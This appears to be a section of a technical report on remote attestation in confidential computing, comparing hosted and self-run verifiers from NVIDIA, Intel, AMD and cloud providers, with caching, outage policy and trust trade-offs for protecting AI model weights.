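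Ten days before NVIDIA's deadline, the OCSP service changed the header that carries the key. NVIDIA describes the change as incompatible with earlier versions and requires version 2.6.2 or later of its client software. Customers who had prepared early with the old header would have had to update again.

NVIDIA provides its free tier for research and development "AS-IS", without enterprise support or a service level agreement (NVIDIA, 2025). Customers may use it only for internal testing, development and research, not in production. NVIDIA collects the customer's IP address and data that uniquely identifies the customer's GPUs, and deletes this information when it no longer needs it. If the company in the example served paying users through the free tier, it would break the terms and have no promise of availability.

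AMD's KDS may also limit requests, typically when it receives identical ones within ten seconds. It returns error 429 and the time the client should wait. The company could easily hit this limit by accident if it starts 20 VMs on one server. All of them have the same chip and patch levels, so 20 separate verifiers would send the same request. A client that retries every second makes the problem worse. A shared cache would send the request once and give the certificate to all 20 verifiers.

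### Services that end

A vendor can shut down a hosted verifier permanently, as Intel did with its SGX attestation service based on the EPID signature scheme. According to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*, the company discontinued the service, including every version of its interface, on 2 April 2025. It had already limited access to the test environment on 29 September 2024, according to Intel's *End of Life Announcement*.

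Intel directed customers to Trust Authority or to its software for verifying the newer kind of quote. Customers whose processors could produce such quotes could switch by changing their software. Those whose processors supported only EPID would have needed new hardware, because the processor determines the kind of signature.

The older design, EPID, depended more on Intel. A customer sent its quote to Intel's service and received a signed report, whereas anyone with the right collateral can check a newer quote. Intel said a main reason for dropping EPID from its newer server processors was that data centre customers wanted more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure.

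Verifiers can also lose access to collateral when a service retires an old interface. Intel planned to retire versions 2 and 3 of its provisioning service's interface in October 2025, but Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, announced an extension to 30 April 2026. A verifier that still used those versions after that date could not have fetched new data, although its cached copies might have hidden the problem until they expired.

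A small operator can shut down permanently. Enarx, an open-source system for running programs in TEEs, relied on central services for attestation and for distributing programs. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) reports that Enarx's parent company, Profian, shut down in 2023 and that those services have been offline since. Anyone could still copy the code, but they would have to run the services themselves.

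### What a verifier can store

Caching, which means keeping a copy of an earlier answer for reuse, removes calls from the chain. The risk is that the manufacturer has since changed its answer. How serious this is depends on the item:

| Item | How long a copy can last | What the copy can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AMD root and intermediate certificates | 25 years from issue | Revocation of the intermediate certificate |
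| AMD certificate for one chip at one set of patch levels | Seven years from issue | Almost nothing, because AMD's revocation list cannot name one chip |
| Intel patch-level data | About a month in Intel's samples | A newly disclosed flaw or a lower rating |
| Intel revocation list | Until the list's next update is due | A platform that Intel has just revoked |
| NVIDIA manifest | Until its certificate expires, which can be more than a year | Revocation of that certificate, or a corrected manifest |
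| NVIDIA revocation answer without a nonce | One day in NVIDIA's sample | A revocation during that day |
| NVIDIA revocation answer with a nonce | Not reusable for a new request | Only a revocation after the answer |

**AMD certificates** are the easiest items to store. For the same chip and patch levels, AMD always certifies the same key, so a new copy adds only a later expiry date. The root and intermediate certificates can ship with the software. Edgeless Systems builds both into the client for Contrast, its system for confidential containers.

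Customers have to save certificates from AMD's Key Distribution Service (KDS) themselves, as AMD's specification encourages. In the request that the IETF documented, AMD's reply contained a certificate valid until 2032, but it also had a "no-cache" header, which tells ordinary web caches to check with the server before they reuse a copy.

Firmware updates are the weak point of caching because each new patch level needs a new certificate. If the company's provider updated 1,000 servers overnight, the verifier would need 1,000 new certificates the next morning, unless it had fetched them in advance. The company should also keep fetching AMD's revocation list, because a stored chip certificate does not show whether AMD has revoked the intermediate certificate above it.

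**Intel collateral.** Intel's data needs refreshing more often because it contains ratings that change. Verifiers commonly read it from a local cache instead of calling Intel each time. Gramine is a tool for running ordinary programs in SGX, and its guide, *Attestation and Secret Provisioning*, describes a remote user who verifies quotes this way. The cache must refresh its data well before the old copy expires, or an outage at Intel close to the expiry date could make a strict verifier reject every machine.

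Even with careful caching, a verifier depends on Intel to renew its certificates in time. In 2025, Kimura, of Datachain, asked on Intel's forum whether Intel would replace the certificate for signing patch-level data before it expired on 21 May. Kimura's verifier checked the expiry date of all collateral, so it would have stopped working if Intel had renewed the certificate late. Intel replied that it had issued a new certificate.

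Azure runs its own cache, Trusted Hardware Identity Management. Microsoft says the cache regularly fetches Intel's certificates, revocation lists and patch-level data, which improves availability and reduces dependence on outside services. Azure Attestation also uses the cached data, but the cache supports only Azure's confidential computing machines.

Microsoft also says that the cache "confirms the Azure security baseline" that its verifier applies, and that this greatly reduces failures caused by invalid or revoked Intel certificates. Some of those failures would be false alarms, such as when a certificate expires before its replacement arrives, but others could be correct rejections. The cache therefore gives Microsoft influence over when Intel's decisions take effect on Azure, and customers can't tell from Microsoft's description how long Azure might keep accepting a platform after Intel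 has revoked it.

A stored NVIDIA manifest can remain correct for as long as the company uses the same version of the driver or firmware. NVIDIA's service sends no instructions about caching, so the client has to choose how long to keep each file. The service publishes a list of all its manifests, so the company can download the ones it needs before it installs a new driver.

A verifier that saves manifests still has to check their certificates with the OCSP service, because a saved manifest looks the same after NVIDIA revokes its certificate.

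Suppose the OCSP service reports at 9:00 that a GPU's certificate is good, and the answer is valid for a day. If NVIDIA revokes the certificate at 10:00, a verifier with the stored answer can accept the GPU for another 23 hours. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* documentation describes a cache that limits this risk. The customer sets a maximum age, and the cache keeps each answer until it reaches that age or its next update is due, whichever comes first.

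The maximum age also limits how long an outage the verifier can tolerate. With a one-hour limit, a revoked GPU can pass for at most an hour, but a two-hour outage will stop attestation. Raising the limit to a day lets the verifier keep working through most short outages, but it may then miss a revocation for almost a day.

A stored answer can't be reused when each request carries a new nonce, because it contains the nonce from an earlier request. According to a listing by Socket, a software security company, NVIDIA's Python toolkit includes a nonce by default, but customers can switch it off for local GPU attestation. Switching it off makes caching possible but also lets an attacker on the network replay an old answer.

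Even with the nonce enabled, the verifier must require it in the response. The standard for these nonces, published by the RFC Editor, allows a server to omit the nonce from its response, so an attacker could intercept the request and return an older response that has none. The standard suggests short validity periods as a defence. A relying party can also require NVIDIA's `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-nonce-matches` claim to be true.

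According to Intel, customers of its retired SGX service could keep a revocation list until the service reported a version mismatch. They avoided needless downloads and still learned of every update, but only because they had to contact Intel for every verdict anyway.

An attestation token is also a cached result from the verifier. Intel's sample tokens last five minutes and Google's last an hour, while according to Microsoft's FAQ, Azure Attestation tokens last eight hours and customers cannot change this. A VM with an eight-hour token could get its key again during a long outage if the broker accepted the old token and the VM still had the matching private key. A VM would normally lose that private key when it restarted. The old token would also not reflect anything that had happened to the VM since the verifier issued it.

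NVIDIA's local verifier runs on the customer's machine but still calls NVIDIA's RIM and OCSP services, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. Trust Outpost, described in NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, runs on the customer's premises and caches data from both services. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get Trust Outpost.

NVIDIA's *Integration Options* could mislead someone choosing among the options. It rates the local verifier's dependence on the network as medium, but also says the verifier has "zero network dependencies after setup" and recommends it for networks cut off from the internet. On such a network, the local verifier's revocation queries would time out unless the customer had supplied the answers another way.

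### Refusing or continuing

The company has to decide in advance what its broker will do when a check gets no response. If the VM has not received the key before, the broker should refuse to release it, because a refusal interrupts service for some hours, while a wrong release can permanently expose the company's weights.

Continuing without a response is especially risky if an attacker can block the response. The data centre's operator controls the VM's network connection, so if a verifier inside the VM treats a missing revocation response as a good one, an operator with a revoked GPU can pass the revocation check by blocking the query. It is harder for the operator to block calls from a verifier outside the data centre, but it could still wait for a real outage and start its machine then.

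Using a stored answer within its validity period is a reasonable compromise. The broker still relies on a check, but accepts a known and limited delay in learning about revocations. It should refuse once the answer expires. Extending the validity period during an outage would help availability, but it would also let an attacker who can prolong the outage keep using revoked hardware.

The case for continuing is stronger when a VM already has the weights. Shutting it down would not recover anything a compromised VM had already leaked, though it would protect data that users have not yet sent. The company could let the VM keep working for a fixed time, perhaps a few hours, and then stop sending it requests. The rental platform Targon faces a similar choice, because its VMs attest again about every 72 minutes. If it treated a missing answer as a failure, an outage of a little over an hour could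 take every machine out of service.

The broker's logs should therefore record "no answer" separately from "failed". A failed measurement may mean someone has changed the software, so the VM should lose its work at once. A timeout calls for another attempt and an alert to staff. If the company wants a manual override for long outages, it should require approval from two people and limit the override to machines that passed recently, because an attacker who knows about the override has a reason to cause an outage.

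## When the cloud operator or chip maker is also the verifier

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer use a machine without trusting its operator. If the customer sends the machine's evidence to a verifier run by the same operator, the operator approves its own machine and the customer seems to be trusting the operator again. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), part of a draft framework from the US non-profit research organisation, lists a compromised, coerced or hostile verification service among a customer's possible adversaries. Such a service could pass evidence that ought to fail, issue a token for the wrong machine, or withhold tokens.

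The objection is strongest for forged approvals. Suppose the company with the secret weights rents an Intel machine from Google and accepts tokens from Google's verifier. Google could then read the weights by signing a false token, whereas without using its verifier it would have to defeat the processor's protection or hide something in the firmware it supplies. A technician who controls Google's servers presumably can't sign tokens, so the company is still protected from that technician, though not from Google acting as a whole or under a government's orders.

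An operator also has an interest in what its verifier accepts. Patching a fleet can mean restarting customers' machines, so an operator that has fallen behind on patches has little reason to reject its own unpatched servers. The verifier's policy can become lenient without anyone acting dishonestly.

Withholding attestation results gives a cloud operator almost no extra power, because the operator can already switch off the VM. MITRE leaves denial of service out of scope for this reason.

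### What the comparative studies found

Two academic studies examined how far customers can verify cloud machines without trusting the cloud. In both, customers do their own verification, so the studies show how much trust is still required without the operator's verifier.

Scopelliti and colleagues examined AMD SEV-SNP machines on three clouds in March 2024, using public documentation and their own experiments. They scored each cloud twice on their attestation scale, which runs from 0 (no attestation) to 4 (attestation of all the software), once assuming that the customer trusts the cloud provider and once assuming that the customer doesn't.

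| Cloud | Level with trust in the provider | Level without it | What limited the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 4 | 2 | The vTPM that measures the kernel runs in Amazon's hypervisor, outside the protected VM |
| Google Cloud | 4 | 1 | The firmware was proprietary, so customers could not review it |
| Azure | 4 | 0 | Customers could not tell a current hardware report from a replayed one |

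Amazon's score of 2 would not be enough to protect the weights. At that level the customer knows which firmware started, but not which operating system the firmware loaded. A malicious operating system could put an attacker's public key in a genuine hardware report, and the broker would then encrypt the model key for the attacker, whose own computer would not need to be a TEE. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a customer who stops at this level is in practice about as exposed as one who does no attestation.

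They trace the low scores to provider software inside the VM and to provider-run components that take part in attestation. As one remedy, they suggest starting the VM on the customer's own hardware, attesting it fully there, and then moving it to the cloud while it runs. AMD's and Intel's technologies support such moves, but no cloud provider offered them to customers.

Eisoldt and colleagues studied five products in early 2025: AMD confidential VMs on all three clouds, Google's Intel VMs and Azure's confidential containers. They asked whether a customer could tie the evidence to a particular VM, whether anyone could reproduce the measurements, and which software and companies the customer had to trust. None of the five products met their standard, which was that the customer should have to trust only the chip maker.

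Their results for AWS show that a provider can be open about one layer and still remain in control. Amazon publishes its firmware's source code, and customers can reproduce the measurement. But a closed-source Amazon tool modifies the customer's disk image before launch, and the customer can't export the modified image. So the customer couldn't work out the expected measurement of its own operating system, even if a trustworthy component measured it. Only Google's Intel VMs had measurements that could identify a particular VM. On the other products, a tampered VM could impersonate the customer's without the customer noticing.

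Eisoldt and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, these shortcomings make the products "superfluous". That goes too far, because it treats a cloud provider as either fully trusted or fully hostile. A customer who trusts Amazon as a company may still want protection from one of its administrators. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues, 2026), leaves out "superfluous" but still says that the findings contradict the providers' claims to offer confidential computing.

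Microsoft now uses an open-source paravisor on its newer Intel machines. Google publishes signed reference values for its firmware, and its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to compare them with a quote. A match confirms that the firmware is Google's, but customers still can't read its source code.

Eisoldt and colleagues also point out that some customers want protection mainly from each other. This is true of the company and the clinic in the Confidential Space example. If neither suspects Google, both can reasonably rely on Google's verifier. Other customers can't choose to trust the provider. The German digital health agency gematik, for example, requires some services to make it technically impossible for the infrastructure provider to obtain the encryption keys.

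The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, reached a similar view in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). ANSSI ran no experiments and cites Scopelliti and colleagues, so its paper doesn't independently confirm their results. It recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer of defence, particularly against other tenants on the same server. If the provider itself may be hostile, ANSSI tells customers to use a provider they trust or dedicated hardware in a place they control, rather than rely on confidential computing.

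ANSSI is also sceptical of services that a provider runs inside its own enclaves, because customers can never "meaningfully attest" them. It advises treating them with the same caution as ordinary services. Hosted verifiers seem to fit this description, although Microsoft and Intel let customers check more than ANSSI's wording suggests.

For customers who face attacks from the host, ANSSI's design places both the verifier and the keys with a trusted third party outside the cloud. This reduces availability, because a failure of the cloud, the third party or the link between them stops the whole system. Bringing one's own keys to the cloud's key service doesn't give the same protection, since the cloud provider still controls how they are used.

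### Amazon's Nitro Enclaves

The operator's role is even larger in another AWS product, Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated compartments that customers can create alongside their ordinary Amazon VMs. Amazon's hypervisor enforces the isolation, and Amazon signs the evidence. Customers can have Amazon's key management service check that evidence before it releases a key. In that case, Amazon is the verifier as well as the builder and operator of the system. Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro Enclaves out of their study because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider.

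*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says Nitro lacks memory encryption and offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access. The engineer still calls Nitro the cleanest model of the three big clouds. A Nitro attestation is a single signed document with one certificate chain, so it is easy to check, and Amazon is openly the only party users have to trust.

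If the company moved its key to its own broker, the broker would still depend on Amazon's signature, with no other company's signature to check it against. Amazon could forge evidence for a Nitro Enclave on its own, whereas Google would need Intel's help or a stolen Intel key to forge the hardware evidence for an Intel machine on Google's cloud.

Amazon's AMD machines are different. AMD's certificates back the evidence, and Amazon leaves verification to the customer.

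### The case for letting the operator verify

One argument for using the operator's verifier is that customers would verify evidence badly themselves. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), an internet standards draft, calls it "unrealistic" to expect every relying party to be able to appraise evidence. ANSSI agrees that checking firmware versions and security options is tedious and easy to get wrong. This is a good reason to get help, but it doesn't limit the operator's powers. A hosted verifier also leaves room for mistakes, such as the faulty AWS policies that NCC Group (2025) warned about.

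Operators also have better information about firmware than their customers do. Google knows which firmware it will install next week, so its reference values should be ready in time, whereas a customer's own list might be out of date after an update and reject a healthy machine. Using the operator's data makes such errors less likely, but it doesn't stop an operator from deliberately choosing a lenient standard.

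Running the verifier in an enclave makes it harder for staff and intruders to forge approvals, if customers check the enclave's evidence. It offers much less protection against the company that writes and signs the enclave's code, and it does not prevent refusals to approve.

The remaining argument is that cheating would cost a cloud provider too much. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a provider that attacked its own machines would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. The essay on physical integrity quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who argues that a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions. In Glaze's view, confidential computing can't realistically remove the need to trust the host, but it can make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

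The argument that reputation deters abuse depends on someone discovering the abuse. A physical attack in a guarded data centre would involve several people and leave traces. A forged token might need only one person with access to the signing key, and it would look like any other token in the broker's log. The threat to reputation therefore probably deters large schemes more than it deters a single forgery. It does little to prevent lenient standards, which look like ordinary business decisions, or refusals that the provider's terms allow.

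Reputation also restrains a provider less when a government gives the order and forbids the provider to talk about it. According to the essay, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and can prohibit the recipient from disclosing the demand. Secret demands are therefore routine, but this is not evidence that anyone has ever ordered a provider to sign a false token.

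### A chip maker that also runs the verifier

A customer who uses an Intel processor already trusts Intel to have built it properly, so using Intel's verifier might seem to require no additional trust. The same would apply to NVIDIA's verifier.

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), the main document of MITRE's draft, separates two kinds of trust. A customer who checks a certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root trusts the manufacturer's hardware and certificate system. A customer who accepts a token from the manufacturer's online service also trusts the manufacturer to operate that service. The framework does not rank these options and leaves the choice to each customer's circumstances.

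MITRE's *Annex A Compliance Control Mapping* (2026) says that some security rules, including parts of the US government's FedRAMP High programme for cloud services, require evidence independent of the cloud provider. Under MITRE's scheme, only evidence that leads directly to the chip maker's root qualifies, so a token from Intel's service would not count even though Intel doesn't run the cloud. For GPUs, MITRE's *Annex B Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026) finds no such direct route on managed clouds yet, so a customer who followed the scheme strictly would have to treat NVIDIA's verdict as not applicable.

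A processor's design is fixed when it leaves the factory, apart from its firmware, but a signing service continuously answers requests from the internet and must keep its key available to do so. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, says that AMD keeps its root key in dedicated security hardware and uses it only to sign the intermediate keys. An intruder would probably find a verifier's token-signing key easier to reach than that root key.

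The contrast is only partial, because AMD also signs chip certificates on request, and a thief with AMD's signing key could certify a fake processor. A customer might catch this forgery by requesting the certificate from AMD again and comparing the keys, since AMD always certifies the same key for a given chip and set of patch levels. The customer would have nothing similar to compare with a forged verifier token.

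A government could also target customers more narrowly by coercing a verification service than by having a chip weakened. A weakness built into a processor would affect every buyer, take years to reach data centres, and remain there for researchers to find. A false token could affect a single customer for five minutes. ANSSI says that the security of confidential computing assumes an uncompromised manufacturer, so attackers who can coerce the manufacturer are out of scope regardless of how the customer verifies.

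Avoiding the hosted verifier would not remove this risk. AMD holds the seeds for the signing keys that cloud providers share across their processors, so anyone who could compel AMD to hand over a seed could forge evidence without a verifier's help. The physical integrity essay suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep secret key material for every processor they ship, but its author calls the argument speculative.

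A service can also treat customers differently. Intel's and NVIDIA's services can identify a customer by its API key, so they could refuse that customer or apply different rules to it. A processor can't single out customers this way because it signs evidence without information about who will check it. Being able to withhold results therefore gives a chip maker more power. Intel can't switch off a processor it has already sold, but it can stop issuing tokens to the processor's user.

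Intel's hosted service adds less to its control over the standards than NVIDIA's does. Intel rates its own platforms' patches in the data that every verifier uses, so a customer who runs its own verifier still starts from Intel's ratings. NVIDIA similarly publishes reference values, but its hosted service also produces an overall result under rules that NVIDIA does not fully explain.

Despite these risks, a chip maker's verifier is usually a better check on a cloud operator than the operator's own. To get a false token from Intel, someone at the cloud provider would need an accomplice at Intel or a way to deceive its service. *Confidential computing*, by Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (2025), says that collusion between a cloud provider and a hardware supplier would be extremely difficult to carry out and even harder to keep secret. It gives no evidence for this, but the claim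 is plausible for forged signatures. The claim is less reassuring for firmware, because Intel may get the reference values for a cloud's firmware from the cloud provider.

### What NVIDIA learns from each check

An online verifier also lets the manufacturer collect information about its customers, which the chip alone does not. NVIDIA collects IP addresses, GPU identities and device certificates, and says it uses them to provide the attestation service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. Its notice sets no fixed period for deleting them.

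These records could reveal a lot about the company with the secret weights. If its VMs contact NVIDIA directly, someone who can read the records might see how many GPUs the company uses, roughly where they are, how often it restarts them and when it adds more. An API key could link this activity to the company's account. If the company goes through Intel Trust Authority, NVIDIA may see Intel's address instead of the VM's, but Intel passes on the company's NVIDIA key if there is one, and Intel also learns about the machine.

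According to the draft *RATS Privacy Framework* (2026), encryption and narrower policies can limit what a verifier receives, but the verifier must still get enough information to appraise the evidence. A customer that checks its own GPUs keeps the full reports to itself, but it still tells NVIDIA which certificates it is checking whenever it asks whether NVIDIA has revoked them.

The same data makes it possible for a service to identify a particular customer or GPU and treat it differently from others. The data may also help a service that checks evidence for many customers detect one device identity appearing in two places at once, which a single customer's verifier would be much less likely to detect.

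### Evidence signed with a stolen hardware key

All appraisal assumes that the signing key is still inside the device. Anyone who extracts the key can sign any measurements they like, and checking the signature will not show that the evidence came from elsewhere. This affects a customer's own verifier as much as Microsoft's or Intel's.

TEE.fail showed in October 2025 that this can happen with current processors. According to SecurityWeek, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The attack requires physical access to the server. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that some of the secret attestation keys came from fully updated machines in trusted status. According to the physical integrity essay, a forged TDX quote with nonsensical measurements received Intel's highest rating in one test.

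The researchers also used the stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing, so that AI workloads could run without any TEE protection. A thief could therefore forge a processor quote with the measurements in the company's policy and combine it with genuine evidence from a GPU. The broker would then release the model key to an unprotected machine.

Intel and AMD both say that their products aren't designed to resist this kind of physical attack. According to the essay, AMD plans no firmware update and microcode can't fix Intel's memory encryption. That leaves revocation, although AMD's lists can't single out one chip. Only the manufacturer can revoke a certificate for everyone, and it must first learn that the key was stolen. Intel updated its lists after TEE.fail announced its attack, but a thief who used a key rarely and quietly might never give Intel a reason to revoke it.

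Lists of rejected devices have the same weakness, whether a customer keeps its own or a hosted verifier keeps one for all its customers, because someone has to discover the theft first.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, the Milan family. According to the *AMD SEV-SNP* primer, the attack is enough to forge attestation reports for any patch level on affected chips. An attacker with the root secret can derive the signing key for every firmware version, so requiring newer firmware no longer helps.

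Revoking the Milan family's intermediate certificate would also disable attestation on uncompromised machines, so AMD would have to weigh the security of relying parties against the interests of the customers who own those processors. The company can refuse Milan processors in its own policy without waiting for AMD to decide, because AMD's certificates state the product family.

### Proof of Cloud

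TEE.fail changes the argument about verifier independence because the attack requires physical access, which a good cloud provider prevents. Rezabek and colleagues point out that attestation shows what code is running but not where the machine is, so a customer who trusts only the chip maker can't tell whether a server is in a guarded data centre or an attacker's basement.

The cloud operator knows where its machines are, so its verdict can include useful location information that the chip maker's signature lacks. *TEE engineering Part 1* gives this as the main advantage of Microsoft's verifier, whose signature attests that the TEE is running in Microsoft's cloud and not in a laboratory set up to extract secrets.

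Rezabek and colleagues propose a way to show that a VM is running in the provider's data center without handing the whole appraisal to the operator. Their design, Data Center Execution Assurance, requires both a TDX quote, which traces back to Intel, and a quote from a TPM or vTPM whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. Both quotes record the VM's boot, so the verifier can check that the corresponding measurements match. Many VMs can run the same firmware, so the comparison also covers the configuration, the kernel and later software. A server in someone's basement might have a valid Intel quote, but it would lack a matching TPM quote certified by the provider.

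The prototype runs on Google's bare-metal Intel servers, which customers rent without Google's usual virtualisation software. The design doesn't currently work with AMD SEV-SNP, which lacks the necessary runtime registers, or with Azure's machines, where the paravisor's measurements don't correspond to those of the customer's system. If someone breaks the link between the two quotes, the customer still has the TEE's usual protection.

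According to zkVerify (2025), a member of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, the alliance maintains a public registry that links hardware identities to facilities it has verified, and several members must check and sign each entry. The physical integrity essay describes the project at an early stage, when people had to inspect each processor, customers couldn't yet search the registry, and the planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring weren't in use. Requiring several members to sign reduces dependence on any one cloud provider, but inspecting processors one by one will be slow.

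Intel has designed a standard signed statement, called a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator declares that it controls a particular platform. Flashbots, a company that develops blockchain infrastructure, prefers this approach because any hosting company could use it. But the essay reports that the tools were not ready, and Flashbots has adopted an approach from Google because it already works.

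Google's version is a public registry of its TDX hosts. The customer's verifier takes the platform's identifier from the certificate in the quote and looks it up in the registry. The entry gives the host's location and when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also puts a hash of the VM's project number, zone and instance number into the quote, so a customer can check that the quote belongs to its own VM. Google's tutorial runs these checks inside the VM for demonstration. The company should run them on its broker instead and take the expected project and instance numbers from its own records, since a malicious VM could report false results.

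This check would catch a quote forged with a key from a thief's own server, because that server would not be in Google's registry. It would miss one forged with a key stolen from a server inside Google's data centres, or from a server that Google had sold but forgotten to remove from the registry. Physical security doesn't necessarily stop attacks like the one on Milan, which don't require physical access.

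All these methods require trusting the data centre's operator again, but for a narrower purpose than running the verifier. Google can confirm that a machine is in its fleet while the company or another verifier checks the firmware, patches and program. According to the essay, there was no known equivalent to Intel's endorsement for AMD machines. AMD's closest offering is the VLEK certificate, which names the cloud provider.

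## Running your own verifier

A customer can appraise the evidence itself instead of depending on someone else's verdict. The company with the secret weights would run a verifier beside its key broker, on a machine it controls. The broker would accept only that verifier's results, so a forged token from Intel, Google or Microsoft would be useless to a thief. The company would still need data from the chip makers, and it would take over work that hosted services otherwise do.

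### What the company has to provide

The verifier has to run outside the control of the data centre's operator, who could otherwise loosen its policy, or read the model key if the broker kept the key on the same machine. Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee*, the manual for the open-source verifier and key broker Trustee, lists a local server, a trusted third party and another enclave as suitable places. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* tells customers to keep Trustee off the cluster that runs the workload. Trustee needs neither a GPU nor a confidential computing processor, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation* guide. An ordinary server in the company's office would do, provided that the VMs can connect to it.

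If the company put its verifier in an enclave on a second cloud, it would first have to attest that enclave. This is easier than checking a hosted verifier, because the company chose the code and can calculate its hash.

A verifier you run yourself needs the same collateral from the chip makers as a hosted one, and it can fetch most of this automatically and keep copies.

Reference values take more work because someone has to supply the expected measurements. In Red Hat's build of Trustee, the list of these values starts empty, and Red Hat (2026) provides a tool called `veritas` to fill it. The company running the verifier gives the tool the processor type, the version of OpenShift (Red Hat's Kubernetes platform), the kernel command line, the maximum number of CPUs and the VM's start-up settings. If someone later adds a kernel option, a healthy VM may fail attestation until the company runs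 the tool again.

Red Hat also builds the VM's initial file system, which contains the NVIDIA driver. *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* in NVIDIA's design for protecting model weights lists that file system among the parts whose updates change the VM's measurements. The processor's evidence can therefore cover the kernel driver, which the GPU's report leaves out. But the company is trusting Red Hat's build unless it builds the file system itself.

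The same design puts a "key-release authority" in charge of the reference values, the verifier's policy and the release policy. By default, this authority has no administrative access to the servers (NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*). The company should take this role itself. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* makes the authority and the confidential computing software's vendor joint owners of the key-release services, including the reference values. If the company left those services to the vendor, it would still be relying on an outside verifier.

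The company also holds the key that signs the verifier's results. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, the certificate for checking Trustee's tokens is part of the operator's own configuration. No outside party can issue a token that the broker will accept, but the company now has to protect the signing key.

The company has to protect Trustee's administrator key just as carefully, because anyone with that key can change the policies and reference values. The standard Docker installation generates the key and saves it in `kbs/config/private.key`. Anyone who stole this file could add the measurements of the near-copy that steals weights to the approved list, and the company's own verifier would then approve that copy.

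By default, Trustee stores the secrets it releases as ordinary files. It can use a hardware security module instead, but an intruder who controlled the broker could still get the model key, because the broker has to retrieve it in readable form. Trustee can also keep secrets in Azure Key Vault, but Microsoft would then hold the key again.

### How Trustee handles the model key

Trustee has three parts: a key broker, an attestation service that appraises evidence, and a store of reference values. For a VM with an NVIDIA GPU, they work like this:

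1. The VM contacts the broker and receives a challenge.
2. The VM collects the GPU's evidence and includes a hash of it in the data that the processor signs, which ties the two together.
3. The broker passes all the evidence to the attestation service, which checks the processor's report with its own code.
4. In the default setup, the attestation service sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's hosted verifier, NRAS.
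5. The attestation policy compares the measurements with the reference values and scores each device in eight categories, such as hardware, configuration and executables.
6. Trustee signs a token with the scores and returns it to the VM.
7. The VM requests the model key, and the broker applies its release policy to the token.

In Red Hat's sample token, the processor and the GPU both have the overall status "affirming", although each scores 0 in five of the eight categories. A 0 means that the verifier makes no claim about that category, so the status is based only on the other three, which are hardware, configuration and executables.

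The release policy is the easiest part to get wrong. According to Confidential Containers, the default policy releases secrets to any machine unless its evidence comes from the test program that produces fake evidence. A requester needs a real TEE, but the policy guarantees nothing about the software inside it, so the near-copy would receive the model key. Red Hat's "Restricted" profile is safer because it requires an affirming result for both the processor and the GPU.

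The manual also has stricter examples, but they test only the processor. The company would need both of these lines:

```
input["submods"]["cpu0"]["ear.status"] == "affirming"
input["submods"]["gpu0"]["ear.status"] == "affirming"
```

The company also has to control which container runs. Trustee's default attestation policy is written for Kata, software that runs each group of containers in its own small VM. A program inside that VM enforces a policy on what the host may ask it to do. The host supplies this policy in the start-up settings, and the processor's evidence includes a hash of those settings. If the company never checked the hash, the operator could run the near-copy as a container inside an otherwise approved VM.

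Red Hat sells a supported build of Trustee, now at version 1.2, and kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) describes confidential containers based on the project. NVIDIA uses Trustee in its reference designs, and its documentation shows Trustee paired with the HashiCorp Vault key store in FLARE, NVIDIA's software for training a model across several organisations. Red Hat has also moved confidential GPUs on customers' own servers from preview to general availability, with support for several GPUs on NVIDIA's DGX B200 systems.

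### A self-hosted verifier with NVIDIA's verdict

A company that installs Trustee and keeps the defaults still uses NVIDIA's hosted verifier, NRAS. In Red Hat's build, one configuration line sets the type of the NVIDIA verifier to "Remote", and the default GPU policy needs no reference values because NRAS makes all the comparisons. An internal Red Hat ticket, *Implement NVIDIA NRAS based Trustee for CoCo with GPU on Bare Metal*, gives a commercial reason, which is that customers and NVIDIA may want NRAS as "the primary choice of attestation".

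Trustee also has a local mode, in which the customer supplies the GPU's expected measurements and Trustee compares them itself. Red Hat did not support this mode in version 1.12 of its container software, and its announcement of version 1.13 still names NRAS as the GPU verifier. Version 1.13 extends offline attestation, already available for AMD SEV-SNP, to Intel TDX, but the announcement does not mention offline attestation for GPUs. A company with no internet connection should therefore test the GPU check before relying on it.

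NVIDIA can still approve a bad GPU or refuse a good one. But a false GPU verdict would help an attacker less than a false token from a hosted verifier, because the VM must also pass the company's own check of the processor's evidence. The attacker would need an approved VM with a compromised GPU attached. The near-copy would fail the company's check even if NVIDIA approved its GPU.

### NVIDIA's three arrangements

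NVIDIA calls its options for GPU attestation NVIDIA-managed, hybrid and customer-managed. They differ in who compares the measurements and how often the customer has to contact NVIDIA:

| Arrangement | What compares the measurements | Remaining calls to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA-managed | NRAS | Every check goes to NRAS, which uses NVIDIA's manifests and revocation service |
| Hybrid | NVIDIA's local GPU verifier | Manifests and certificate status |
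| Customer-managed | Trust Outpost, on the customer's premises | Updates to the stored manifests and revocation data |

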